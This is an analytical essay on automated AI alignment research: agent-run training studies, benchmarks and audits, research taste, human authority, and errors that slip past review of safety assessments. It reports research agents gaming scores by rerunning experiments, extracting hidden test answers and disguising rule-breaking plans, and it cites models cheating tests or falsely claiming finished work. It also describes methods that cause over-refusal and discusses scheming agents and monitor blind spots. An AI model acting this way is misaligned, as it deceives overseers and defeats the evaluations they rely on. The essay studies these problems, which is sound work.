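| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
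| Sycophancy | 26% | Users who push back over several turns |

A hidden benchmark is a useful test, but one is not always enough. The prompt-injection method that failed on two benchmarks closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden one, so a researcher who checked only that benchmark would have thought the method worked. The hidden benchmarks also tested the same underlying problem in new settings. For example, Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms. They tested whether a fix for lying under pressure works with new kinds of pressure, but not whether it also makes a model refuse to lie on instruction.

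### Audits by another AI

Benchmarks use fixed questions, so Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran audits of one, three or five conversation turns and scored the worst moment in each from 1 (safest) to 10. The agents' best methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length. They also helped on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had worked with, although none had more than 14 billion parameters.

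The audits sometimes show a smaller improvement than the benchmarks. On deception, the winning method closed 82% of the benchmark gap, but its audit score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to the best possible score. A mid-ranked method did just as well in the audit. On prompt injection, the winner cut the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, but the mid-ranked method also cut it to 2.5.

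So in these two cases, most of the benefit came from reaching a reasonably good method, and further progress on the benchmarks made little difference in the audits. Chen and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, models this small may be unable to become much safer, or further benchmark progress may still improve audit results, but slowly. They audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

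### Did the fixes damage the models?

A developer could easily stop a model from lying by making it useless, so every trained model also took three capability tests: 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts with instructions that a program can check. An automatic evaluator compared the results with the untrained model's and rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores that chance variation could explain, lay entirely below the untrained model's.

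Instruction-following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every method passed because each drop was within its confidence interval.

This offers limited reassurance, because the intervals are wide with only 200 prompts. Suppose the untrained model follows its instructions on 140 prompts (70%, with an interval of about 64% to 76%) and the trained model on 116 (58%, with an interval of about 51% to 65%). The intervals just overlap, so the method passes despite a fall of 12 points. A standard test of the difference would find that fall statistically significant.

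Instruction-following fell in all ten runs. If training had no effect on it, each run would be about as likely to show a rise as a fall, and ten falls would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times. That figure is rough because the runs used the same prompts and some used the same model, but a real loss still seems much more likely than bad luck.

Results on the other tests were better. General knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight of the ten runs. Maths scores did so in seven, but fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run. Chen and colleagues accept that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged. In its announcement of the study, Anthropic says that Claude improved the benchmarks for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", which is more than this check can establish.

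A loose limit also becomes less safe when an agent makes hundreds of attempts, because the search can use up whatever loss the limit allows. Chen and colleagues ran two longer trials on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, in which twelve agents spent a week working on ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. They added a check for over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. In the smaller trial, the highest-scoring method got 48 points but failed this check, and the best method that passed got under 22. Of the 73 methods that the checks rejected, 69 made the model refuse too much. The winning methods in both trials only just passed.

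If nobody had measured over-refusal, the agents' best-scoring method would have been one that made the model noticeably less helpful. The outcome depended partly on people predicting how a method could score well while making the model worse.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The 28 researchers that the agents outscored had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for two and a half years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Together they submitted 30 detailed descriptions of training methods, covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

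The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. They closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with about 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. The margin was smallest on deception. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method there did only about 20% better than the best human one, although the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs and the six human ideas averaged 20%. Both of the best methods used the same basic idea, training the model to give the answer it would have given without pressure.

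Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because each human researcher had one attempt and never saw a score, while an agent could train a model, see which benchmark it did poorly on and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods for each failure, so some of it is luck.

The scoring rules made a single attempt particularly risky. A human idea scored zero if it failed to improve one benchmark or damaged a capability too much, and every human idea scored zero on reward hacking and social bias. The agents also got many zeros, but they needed only one method that passed. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the 28 researchers may not have been the strongest in the field, since people at the leading AI companies may have more time and better resources.

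The result is better evidence about cost. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150. Chen and colleagues conclude that people could choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods at a scale no human team could match, and then refine what the agents find. (Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.)

### Claude Sonnet 5 and an early Opus 4.8

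In the main experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. The plan to align AI one generation at a time needs weaker models to improve stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, and the checkpoint scored 158. The checkpoint had received some alignment-related training but had missed most of the process that Anthropic applies before release.

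Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of data, and an automated audit covering all ten failures scored each result. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, increased over-refusal or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested. The winning set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

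This is probably the most striking result in either study, but it is easy to read too much into it. The score measures how a model behaves when another AI tries to provoke ten kinds of failure. Anthropic's full training has to address others too, such as political bias. The 65% was also the best of more than 50 attempts, measured on the same audit whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, which is a serious gap because a developer would normally keep training the checkpoint.

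Anthropic also says the winning data was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That figure appears to compare numbers of training examples. It excludes the attempts that Sonnet 5 discarded, and Anthropic's production data has to serve more purposes. Chen and colleagues are more cautious and say that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. The experiment was also quite an easy test of bootstrapping, since the two models were only two points apart and people could still read everything that Sonnet 5 wrote.

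### Cheating

Agents in both studies looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, when they were supposed to learn from the teacher's labels. Others reran the same experiment until they got a lucky score, or extracted some of the hidden test answers from the scoring server.

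Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of this, and when they blocked one way of cheating, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. The usual precaution, testing a method on questions from a different source, would not have been enough to catch them. Some of the tricks on maths and coding worked just as well on the researchers' harder test questions, which contained the same accidental patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying every method on an entirely new dataset, as they did when they moved methods from chat to maths and coding.

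The August study had stricter rules. Agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, and an AI monitor had to approve their code before training. After each run, another AI read the full record of each agent's work, including its chain of thought (the text a model writes while reasoning), and scored each part for how suspicious it looked. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every record that looked suspicious.

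This process found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score. In 10, it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8, it tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the 39 is among the methods the study reports.

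The monitors may have missed some cases, so the true number could be higher than 39. Agents often gave themselves away by writing down what they were doing. One described resubmitting a model as "just a lottery". For this reason, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it found most of the cheating, but it warns that future models may not be so open. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. Opus 4.8 was also both the researcher and the final reviewer, so the reviewer might have had the same blind spots as the researcher.

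### Problems without a measure

The two studies are good evidence that agents can quickly and cheaply find useful fixes for a failure that people already understand and can measure in several ways. People still had to choose benchmarks that measured different things, keep some of them hidden, decide which side effects to look for, and test the results on new models. When people skipped one of these steps, the agents tended to find methods that improved little besides the score.

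The same evidence can't show that agents would succeed on a problem without a measure. Besides being harder, such problems lack the score that both the agents and the researchers needed. The agents proposed around 150 methods for a typical failure and used the score to find the good ones. The researchers used it to tell that the agents had succeeded. If they had asked the same agents whether a set of experiments shows that a powerful model isn't scheming, the agents would have produced an answer, perhaps a very persuasive one, but the researchers would have had no score like the 0.97 to show whether it was right.

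Chen and colleagues expect this to be a problem even for failures that people could in principle measure. Some have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an AI has been working for days, so an automated researcher couldn't test hundreds of fixes in a weekend.

Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision will eventually offer a way around this. If agents found a method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train AI to judge fuzzier questions, such as whether a research project is well planned. The method would have to be much more dependable than the April methods, which did less well on code and made no clear difference to a commercial model in the one case Wen and colleagues tried.

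## Does choosing the direction give humans control of the result?

Choosing the "direction" of research can mean choosing the problem, the measure of success, or the approach. In the sycophancy project, the approach might be to train the model on polite corrections. A company could leave any one of these choices to people, hand the other two to AI, and still say that people direct its research.

All three call for research taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) divides taste into strategic taste, which it compares to picking a mountain, and tactical taste, which it compares to choosing how to climb it. Choosing a problem takes strategic taste, and choosing an approach takes tactical taste. Anthropic's two studies tested how much people add by choosing the approach, and so far it seems to be fairly little.

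### Starting from a researcher's idea

In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents the 30 ideas they had collected from experienced researchers, each as the starting point for a new run. They compared these runs with 30 others, on the same seven failures, in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully first. They could then improve it, combine it with other ideas, or drop it if something else clearly worked better after a fair trial. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents on one team five different human ideas didn't help either.

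Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need specific guidance from experienced researchers to find methods that score well. But they warn that the comparison "does not test whether human ideas help", because all the agents read the same survey of published research before they began. One more human idea made no measurable difference to agents that already had many. The agents relied heavily on the survey. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. Chen and colleagues tried removing the survey only once, in a sycophancy run, and the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from about 29% to 21%.

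The April study found that looser guidance did help. Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that each had a different starting direction with nine that had none. The agents with directions improved much faster and reached a higher final score. Those without directions soon settled on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own predictions. The directions were very short. Clark, in *Import AI 454*, repeats Anthropic's example, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" (unsupervised elicitation means drawing out what a model knows without labels). A phrase like that contains hardly any research insight, so the directions probably helped mainly by making the agents try different things.

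More detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. During development, Wen and colleagues tried and abandoned a fixed workflow that took agents from ideas to a plan, code, a quick check, full training and analysis. It led agents to start full training before they had tested doubtful assumptions. Preparing a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse than giving vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing power. Claude wrote those ideas, so the result shows a problem with committing to details too early and is only weak evidence about human ideas in particular. Wen and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary because they come from development logs, not full-scale tests.

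The two studies had conflicting results on whether variety helps. In the August study, agents that explored a wider range of ideas didn't score any better. The two teams studied different problems with different versions of Claude, and the August ideas were much more specific than the April directions. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

Wen and colleagues suggest that if taste means picking directions that turn out well, agents might only need to try diverse directions. That could be true when an experiment takes half an hour and a score shows which ideas worked. It is less plausible for a project that takes three months and ends in a result that people have to interpret.

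### What people had already decided

Before the agents started work in the April study, people chose weak-to-strong supervision as the problem, performance gap recovered as the score, and the datasets. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, overlooks these decisions when he writes that proposing directions was the only meaningful role a person played in that study. In August, people chose the ten failures and every benchmark.

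The choice of measure had a much clearer effect than any starting idea. In August, agents scored on a single benchmark found methods that often worked nowhere else, and the over-refusal check ruled out a method that would otherwise have won easily. So people can steer the agents a great deal by choosing what to measure. But they control only how methods are scored, and they get whatever raises the score, including things they would have objected to if they had thought of them.

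Both studies also compared methods only on what people had chosen to measure. The April study measured how accurate the strong model became, and the August study measured safety on several benchmarks for each failure. Two methods can get the same score even if one does more harm that nobody measured. A researcher might prefer a slightly weaker method because she understands why it works, but her choice would score lower in these comparisons. The results therefore suggest that people don't need to supply the approach to get a good score, but they don't show whether a human choice of approach would prevent harm that the benchmarks miss.

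### Can models choose the projects?

People seem least willing to give up the choice of which problem to work on, and one benchmark tests whether models could make that choice. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a model sees two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The benchmark has 92 such pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated 93 human-written proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme, then write 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 (comparable to a typical language model's output) to 5 (comparable to a full-time safety researcher's work). Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and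 revised their scores. They also said how confident they were.

Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals for a question preferred the same one 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. Afterwards, researchers agreed with those outside their discussion 49% of the time, but this rose to 68% for judgements they made with strong confidence.

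Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs.

To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared the correct answer for each pair, set by one researcher, with scores from outside researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person. Suppose the first researcher gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2, making A the correct answer. Baig and colleagues randomly picked one outside researcher's score for A and one for B, possibly from different people. Scores of 3 and 2 counted as agreement because A was still higher. Leaving out ties, the scores agreed with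 the correct answer 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest and was the only one distinguishable from guessing, though only narrowly. Its score could still be luck, because if 19 models each guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best of them would reach 60% about half the time. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is one reason to think it has some real ability.

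Some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score comes from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people, and removing the question helped on those 18 pairs.

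For now, the benchmark is a good reason not to leave the choice of projects to models. Given 20 pairs like these, an experienced researcher would pick the preferred proposal about 15 times, and the best model would pick it about 12 times. Guessing would get 10. The benchmark doesn't record how the projects turned out, so the researchers' preferences could be mistaken, and a model that disagreed with them might have better judgment. But a model probably doesn't have better judgment if its answer depends on which proposal it reads first.

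The 77% figure for people comes from cases that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher was very sure. On the unfiltered choices, which are probably closer to what a research manager faces, experienced people predicted one another's preferences no better than chance. If people make the choice, they control which project goes ahead, but they may not have much assurance that they picked the better one.

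*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure taste, tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations quickly. The models were quite bad at it, but *TastyBench* acknowledges that citations may be a poor measure of taste.

### Judgement calls throughout the work

Leike accepts in *Alignment is not solved* that taste could become a bottleneck, and he suggests ways to compensate. Developers could train models on examples of good taste. They could also let models try many things that a person with better taste would skip, keep the interesting findings, and have the models replicate them many times. He adds that his team spends only a very small fraction of its research time on decisions based on taste.

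The time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance, because a choice made in an afternoon can determine what a team does for three months. Selecting the interesting findings also takes taste, so if the models lack the taste to choose a good direction, someone still has to judge which results are worth keeping.

In the comments, Jacob Pfau, who wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* with Bowkis and others, argued that people can't keep the judgement calls for themselves because these calls run through all of the work. An agent writing code for an experiment decides how to structure it so that others can read it, which results to plot, and which patterns look interesting enough to mention. The task as a whole may be crisp, but it contains dozens of fuzzy decisions. If they were all in one place, people could check that place. Since they are everywhere, people can't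 afford to check them all. (Pfau was also worried that closely related models would make the same mistakes.)

Leike replied that most of these decisions arguably don't matter very much. He expected AI to do more and more of the research for a time while people still evaluated the important results and could adjust their instructions when they noticed a recurring error. He agreed that getting models to perform better on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points. But he thought that to reach the level of a human researcher, developers could simply collect data on how alignment researchers make such decisions. He would leave it to the automated researcher to work out how to go far beyond that level.

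He is probably right that most small decisions are harmless, but the harmful ones are hard to identify because a person who sees only the finished plot can't tell what the agent left out. Collecting the data may also be harder than he suggests. Based on the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, the ten researchers spent a total of about 90 hours on scoring and discussion to produce 92 usable comparisons, about one per hour.

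Pfau then said he worried less about models having bad taste than about them having very good taste that nobody could explain. A new doctoral student mostly follows recent papers and works things out explicitly, but after years of research has a feel for what will be productive and often can't put it into words. An AI researcher that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could develop such a feel very quickly. People would then have to either let the AI steer the research by taste they couldn't examine, or give up much of the productivity that made automation attractive.

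Leike's replies don't settle this dilemma, because he was defending the use of an AI researcher at about human level, and the dilemma gets worse as the AI gets better. The fixed workflow in the April study may be a small example of the second option, since it made the work more predictable but reduced performance. The human ideas in August didn't reduce performance, but the agents were free to abandon them. Nobody has measured what people would lose by insisting on an approach they understood when the agents strongly favoured another.

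### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but often little control over it, and the board may in turn approve whatever the top executives propose.

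In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project and an agent investigates the options and recommends one. If the principal knows the options herself, she picks her favourite. If she doesn't, she approves the agent's recommendation, because it is probably better for her than doing nothing or choosing blindly. The agent then has real authority, although the principal could have overruled him. Leaving out the cost of her own effort, what she can expect to gain is:

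Expected value = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Here E is the chance that she is informed, e is the chance that the agent is informed, and B is what her favourite project is worth to her. α is the average share of that value she gets from the agent's favourite project.

Suppose a research director's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the agent's favourite is worth 60 to her on average, so α is 0.6. She is informed half the time and the agent is informed 90% of the time. Her own choices give her an expected 50. The agent's choice prevails in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of cases, which adds an expected 0.45 × 60 = 27, for a total of 77.

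The director takes on many more agents. She has less time for each, and her chance of being informed about a given project falls to 5%. She can expect 5 from her own choices and 0.95 × 0.9 × 60, or about 51, from the agent's. The total falls from 77 to about 56, and the agent's choice prevails in about 86% of cases. She still approves every project and can still refuse any of them, and nobody has lied to her.

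The same overworked director could expect about 82, more than she started with, if the agent's favourite were worth 90 to her instead of 60. Losing real authority does little harm when the agent wants nearly what the principal wants. This is little comfort with AI, because people keep the right to decide mainly as protection in case the AI's aims or judgement are wrong, and that is when approving its proposals without understanding them does the most harm.

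Aghion and Tirole identify several things that shift real authority towards the agent even when the principal keeps formal authority. One is overload, as in the example. Another is urgency, because a principal who has to decide quickly can investigate less. A third is better measurement of performance, which lets the principal reward the agent for results. The agent then has more reason to find good projects, and the principal has less reason to look for them herself. All three probably have counterparts in automated research, where agents produce more than people can read, companies race to release models, and people who have a good benchmark may be tempted not to study how a method works.

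This is only an analogy. The agent in the model has personal goals, such as an easier job or a better career, while an AI agent's recommendations might differ from what people want simply because training skewed its judgement. In the model, employees also put less effort into finding good projects when they expect their boss to overrule them, so a boss who interferes less can get more initiative. That benefit may not carry over to AI, because an AI agent may search equally hard whether or not anyone is likely to overrule it.

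An uninformed principal still has some power in the model. If one of the options would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent rules that option out. Aghion and Tirole note that this works when she can verify the information the agent gives her. In AI research, people could likewise demand evidence that a method is safe before using it, but they would have to be able to check that evidence.

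### Doing the research together

If people lose real authority by becoming uninformed, one remedy is for them to stay involved in the research. Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, argue for this in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, though not in terms of authority. They object to the goal of self-improving AI, which would do its own research and remove people from the process as soon as possible. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to do research with people.

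People and AI would work together at every stage. They would identify problems, build benchmarks, think of methods, design and run experiments, and analyse errors. They would also develop safety methods and even the values a model should follow. Weston and Foerster point out that models became much better at coding once developers concentrated on it, and they expect the same for collaboration if developers create benchmarks for it and train models to improve on them.

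They claim three advantages over self-improvement: faster progress, research that is more transparent and easier to steer, and a stronger focus on making AI safe for people. They expect faster progress because people and AI are currently good at quite different things, and AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself unaided. They add that past breakthroughs in AI took human researchers much effort and many dead ends, so anything that helps people do research should bring the next ones sooner. The research would be easier to steer, they say, because people who take part at each step have more chances to notice when it is going wrong.

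This position paper offers no experiment comparing the two approaches. Anthropic's results give little support to the claim about speed, at least for problems with a clear score, because agents did as well without a researcher's idea as with one. Human involvement may help more in choosing problems, where people still did better than models on TASTE.

The claim about steering is more convincing. A person who helped design an experiment knows which alternatives the team rejected, but a reviewer who reads only the final report may not. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, joint work keeps the principal informed. It would also help with Hubinger's worry that people who stop doing alignment research won't be able to tell whether an AI is doing it well.

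However, sharing every decision with AI carries a risk. Choosing the measure gives people more control over what agents produce than any other decision. If AI helps write the benchmark as well as the method, any bias in its judgement could affect both, and the benchmark would be a less independent check.

Weston and Foerster also expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions". As that happens, people who collaborate with AI face Pfau's dilemma too. When an AI proposes an experiment based on an intuition it can't explain, its human partner can either accept the proposal or delay the work until she understands it. If she usually accepts, she is directing the research by approving proposals she can't judge.

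Weston and Foerster answer that AI should also extend what its human partners know and can do. This would resolve the dilemma if people could learn fast enough to keep understanding why the AI makes its choices. Weston and Foerster give no evidence that people could, and a person can absorb only so much in the week an AI takes to produce many papers' worth of work. A company may be able to have both fast research and real human influence until AI pulls far ahead of people. After that, keeping people involved would slow the research, and the company would need a reason to accept the delay.

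## Which errors could pass human review without any intent to deceive?

However people and AI divide the research, someone eventually has to decide whether the next system is safe to deploy. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that this decision could go disastrously wrong even if no agent is working against the people it reports to. People could check the research, find it convincing, and deploy a misaligned system they believed was safe.

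*Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a post from early 2025, had already reported John Wentworth's view that disaster would typically come from "AI slop", work that looks good but isn't, rather than from scheming. Bowkis and colleagues turned this worry into an argument with distinct steps, which makes it easier to see where critics disagree.

### From research to a mistaken deployment

The argument runs roughly as follows:

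1. Before they deploy a new system, developers need an overall safety assessment that shows low risk and is well calibrated. (If assessors put the chance of scheming at 1% for each of many systems, about 1% of those systems should turn out to be scheming.)
2. Developers can't measure alignment directly, so they have to judge what each proxy implies and combine those judgements.
3. Human judgement is systematically flawed on these tasks, and agents that learn from it can acquire the same flaws.
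4. The research will therefore contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Even correct results can add up to an overconfident assessment if people combine them wrongly.
5. Other sciences usually discover such errors by trial and error. In alignment, developers may discover one only after they have deployed a misaligned system.

An error that passes review can leave people and agents thinking they have found a way to align the next system when they haven't. If they knew they had failed, they could hold the system back. Such errors can happen without deliberate sabotage, which would be a separate danger.

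A mistake of this kind is more serious under the plan to align AI one generation at a time, because if developers wrongly clear Agent N+1, it joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues add in a footnote that assessing a research agent also requires determining whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the next generation. An agent that is harmless in itself could still fail this test.

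### Errors in single results

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model honest. The agent tested the model on hundreds of factual questions, and the trained model stopped giving false answers. The reviewers approve because they, like the agent, tend to think of honesty as getting the facts right. Nobody has tested whether the model is honest about its own work, such as whether it finished a task. The conclusion is wrong even if the data and calculations are correct.

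An ordinary second review might not help, because the agent may have learned this confusion from people like its reviewers.

As evidence that AI research already contains errors, Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, agents that oversell unfinished work, and reward hacking. These problems seem to get worse on harder tasks. When developers gave models coding tasks that were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. (Both figures date from April 2026, and both companies have released stronger models since.)

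These numbers show that agents often produce misleading work when a task is beyond them, which is worrying for a field full of problems that nobody knows how to solve. But they don't show that such errors survive review, since people had to catch the behaviour to measure it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They are concerned about later agents working on problems that have no test to run.

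Scheming requires a hidden objective, so an isolated lie or an attempt to cheat a test doesn't count. Neither does a false claim to have finished a task, though it also sounds a lot like deception. The argument therefore assumes only that agents have no hidden plan, not that they are always honest, which makes it harder to dismiss.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research contains plenty of errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues think errors in research done by AI are likely to be harder to identify, and they give five reasons.

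Developers train agents partly on people's ratings of their work, which teaches agents to avoid the mistakes that raters notice, so the errors that remain are more likely to be ones that reviewers miss. Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 50, and training removes 45 of those 50 and none of the others. The research has improved, because only 55 errors remain, but reviewers will catch just 5 of them, or 9%, when they used to catch half. If they judge the research by how many errors they find, they will think it is about ten times as good as before, although they still miss 50 errors.

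Reviewers could also come to miss more errors. If raters prefer confident summaries, for example, agents may learn to leave out the awkward results that would have alerted a reviewer. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* compares training on human feedback to a pay scheme that penalises software staff for error messages. Such a scheme removes some faults but makes the rest much less visible. The post adds that this can happen with quite weak systems, because training selects for whatever people systematically overlook.

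Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". If the model being tested can see the name, it can tell what the test is for, and its good behaviour no longer reveals much. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may check the questions and the scoring without thinking about the file name. Other clues are harder to find. Models can sometimes detect who wrote a text from very slight traces, so wording that looks ordinary to a person could leak information about a test.

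The third reason is that AI checkers may share training data or weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If three independent research groups check a result, and each has a 10% chance of missing a particular flaw, all three will miss it about once in 1,000 times. If the three checkers are copies of one model, they may all miss it whenever one does. The chance that all three miss it is then close to 10%, so the two extra checks add almost nothing. Different models can also have this problem if developers trained them on similar data or with the same automatic scorer, because they can inherit the same biases.

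The fourth reason is volume. Suppose 1% of papers contain a serious error that reviewers miss. A group that writes 20 papers will probably have none, but agents that write 1,000 will have about ten. Reviewers may also have to hurry through so much material, which would make them more likely to miss errors.

Finally, people may be unable to evaluate some arguments at all. An AI might recommend trusting a new model because the model's internal activity resembles that of thousands of earlier models that behaved well. If the AI learned to recognize this resemblance from the data and can't describe it in words, a reviewer could check that the data were genuine, but not whether the resemblance was a good reason for trust.

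The five reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much any of them matters. They conclude only that AI research which has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human research. Some differences favour AI. For example, people can keep a complete record of what an agent did, as Chen and colleagues did in August, but nobody has such a record of a human researcher's work.

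Any of these errors does more damage in a measure than in a single experiment. A faulty benchmark for honesty, for example, can mislead everyone who uses it to develop a training method. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once agents invent the measures, a flaw in one would spread to all the research that optimises for it.

### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Agent N might write ten papers that each give some evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents work. Their example is the persona selection model, according to which a language model learns many characters from human writing and later training selects one of them as the assistant. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers lose their value.

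The following example shows how much this can matter, using invented numbers that don't come from the paper. Before reading anything, an assessor thinks the agent is equally likely to be scheming or not. Each paper has an 80% chance of favouring "not scheming" if the agent isn't scheming, and a 40% chance if it is. All ten papers favour "not scheming".

A favourable paper is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, ten favourable ones double the odds against scheming ten times, from even to 1,024 to 1. The chance that the agent is scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

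Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption shared by all ten papers is false. In that case, each paper has an 80% chance of favouring "not scheming" whatever the truth is, so it provides no evidence. The calculation becomes:

Chance of ten favourable papers if the agent isn't scheming = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

Chance of ten favourable papers if it is scheming = (0.8 × 0.4¹⁰) + (0.2 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.0216

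Chance that the agent is scheming = 0.0216 / (0.107 + 0.0216) ≈ 17%

In the second line, the 0.8 before 0.4¹⁰ is the chance that the assumption holds, and the 0.2 is the chance that it fails. An assessor who overlooked the assumption would report a risk about 170 times too low, even though no paper contained a mistake.

Writing more papers of the same kind hardly helps:

| Papers, all favourable | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if a shared assumption may fail |
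|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

The figures in the last column can never fall below one in six, because a scheming agent could produce a long run of favourable papers if the assumption were false. Research on the assumption would be much more useful than more papers. If it reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 10%, the chance of scheming after ten papers would fall to about 9%. An AI workforce that can write hundreds of papers a week could therefore make an assessment look far stronger without making it much more reliable.

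The example is also easier than the real problem, since the assessor knows the papers share one assumption and how likely it is to fail. In practice, people may not know what the papers have in common. A shared habit of thought is harder to spot than a shared technique for studying a model's internal workings. The connections may come from the agents that wrote the papers, the people who reviewed them, or the methods the whole field uses.

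Comparing the papers two at a time isn't enough, either. Ten papers make 45 pairs and 1,000 make almost half a million, and some connections don't show up in any pair. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and asks whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Any two of the answers are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

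Many papers might also share the assumption that models lack some ability. If a new model gains that ability, all their conclusions could fail at once, even though the papers had been reliable for years.

Basing the assessment on a few key papers would leave fewer connections to work out, but with thousands of papers to choose from, people would probably need an agent to pick them. Bowkis and colleagues note that the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter most.

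In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how closely the risks were connected. Each model was reasonable on that evidence, but together they were badly wrong when prices fell. The commenter doubted that combining the evidence better would have helped, because nobody had a reason to question the assumptions that determined what counted as evidence. This suggests a limit to the calculation above, since nobody can estimate the chance that an assumption fails until someone has thought of the assumption.

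### Why trial and error may come too late

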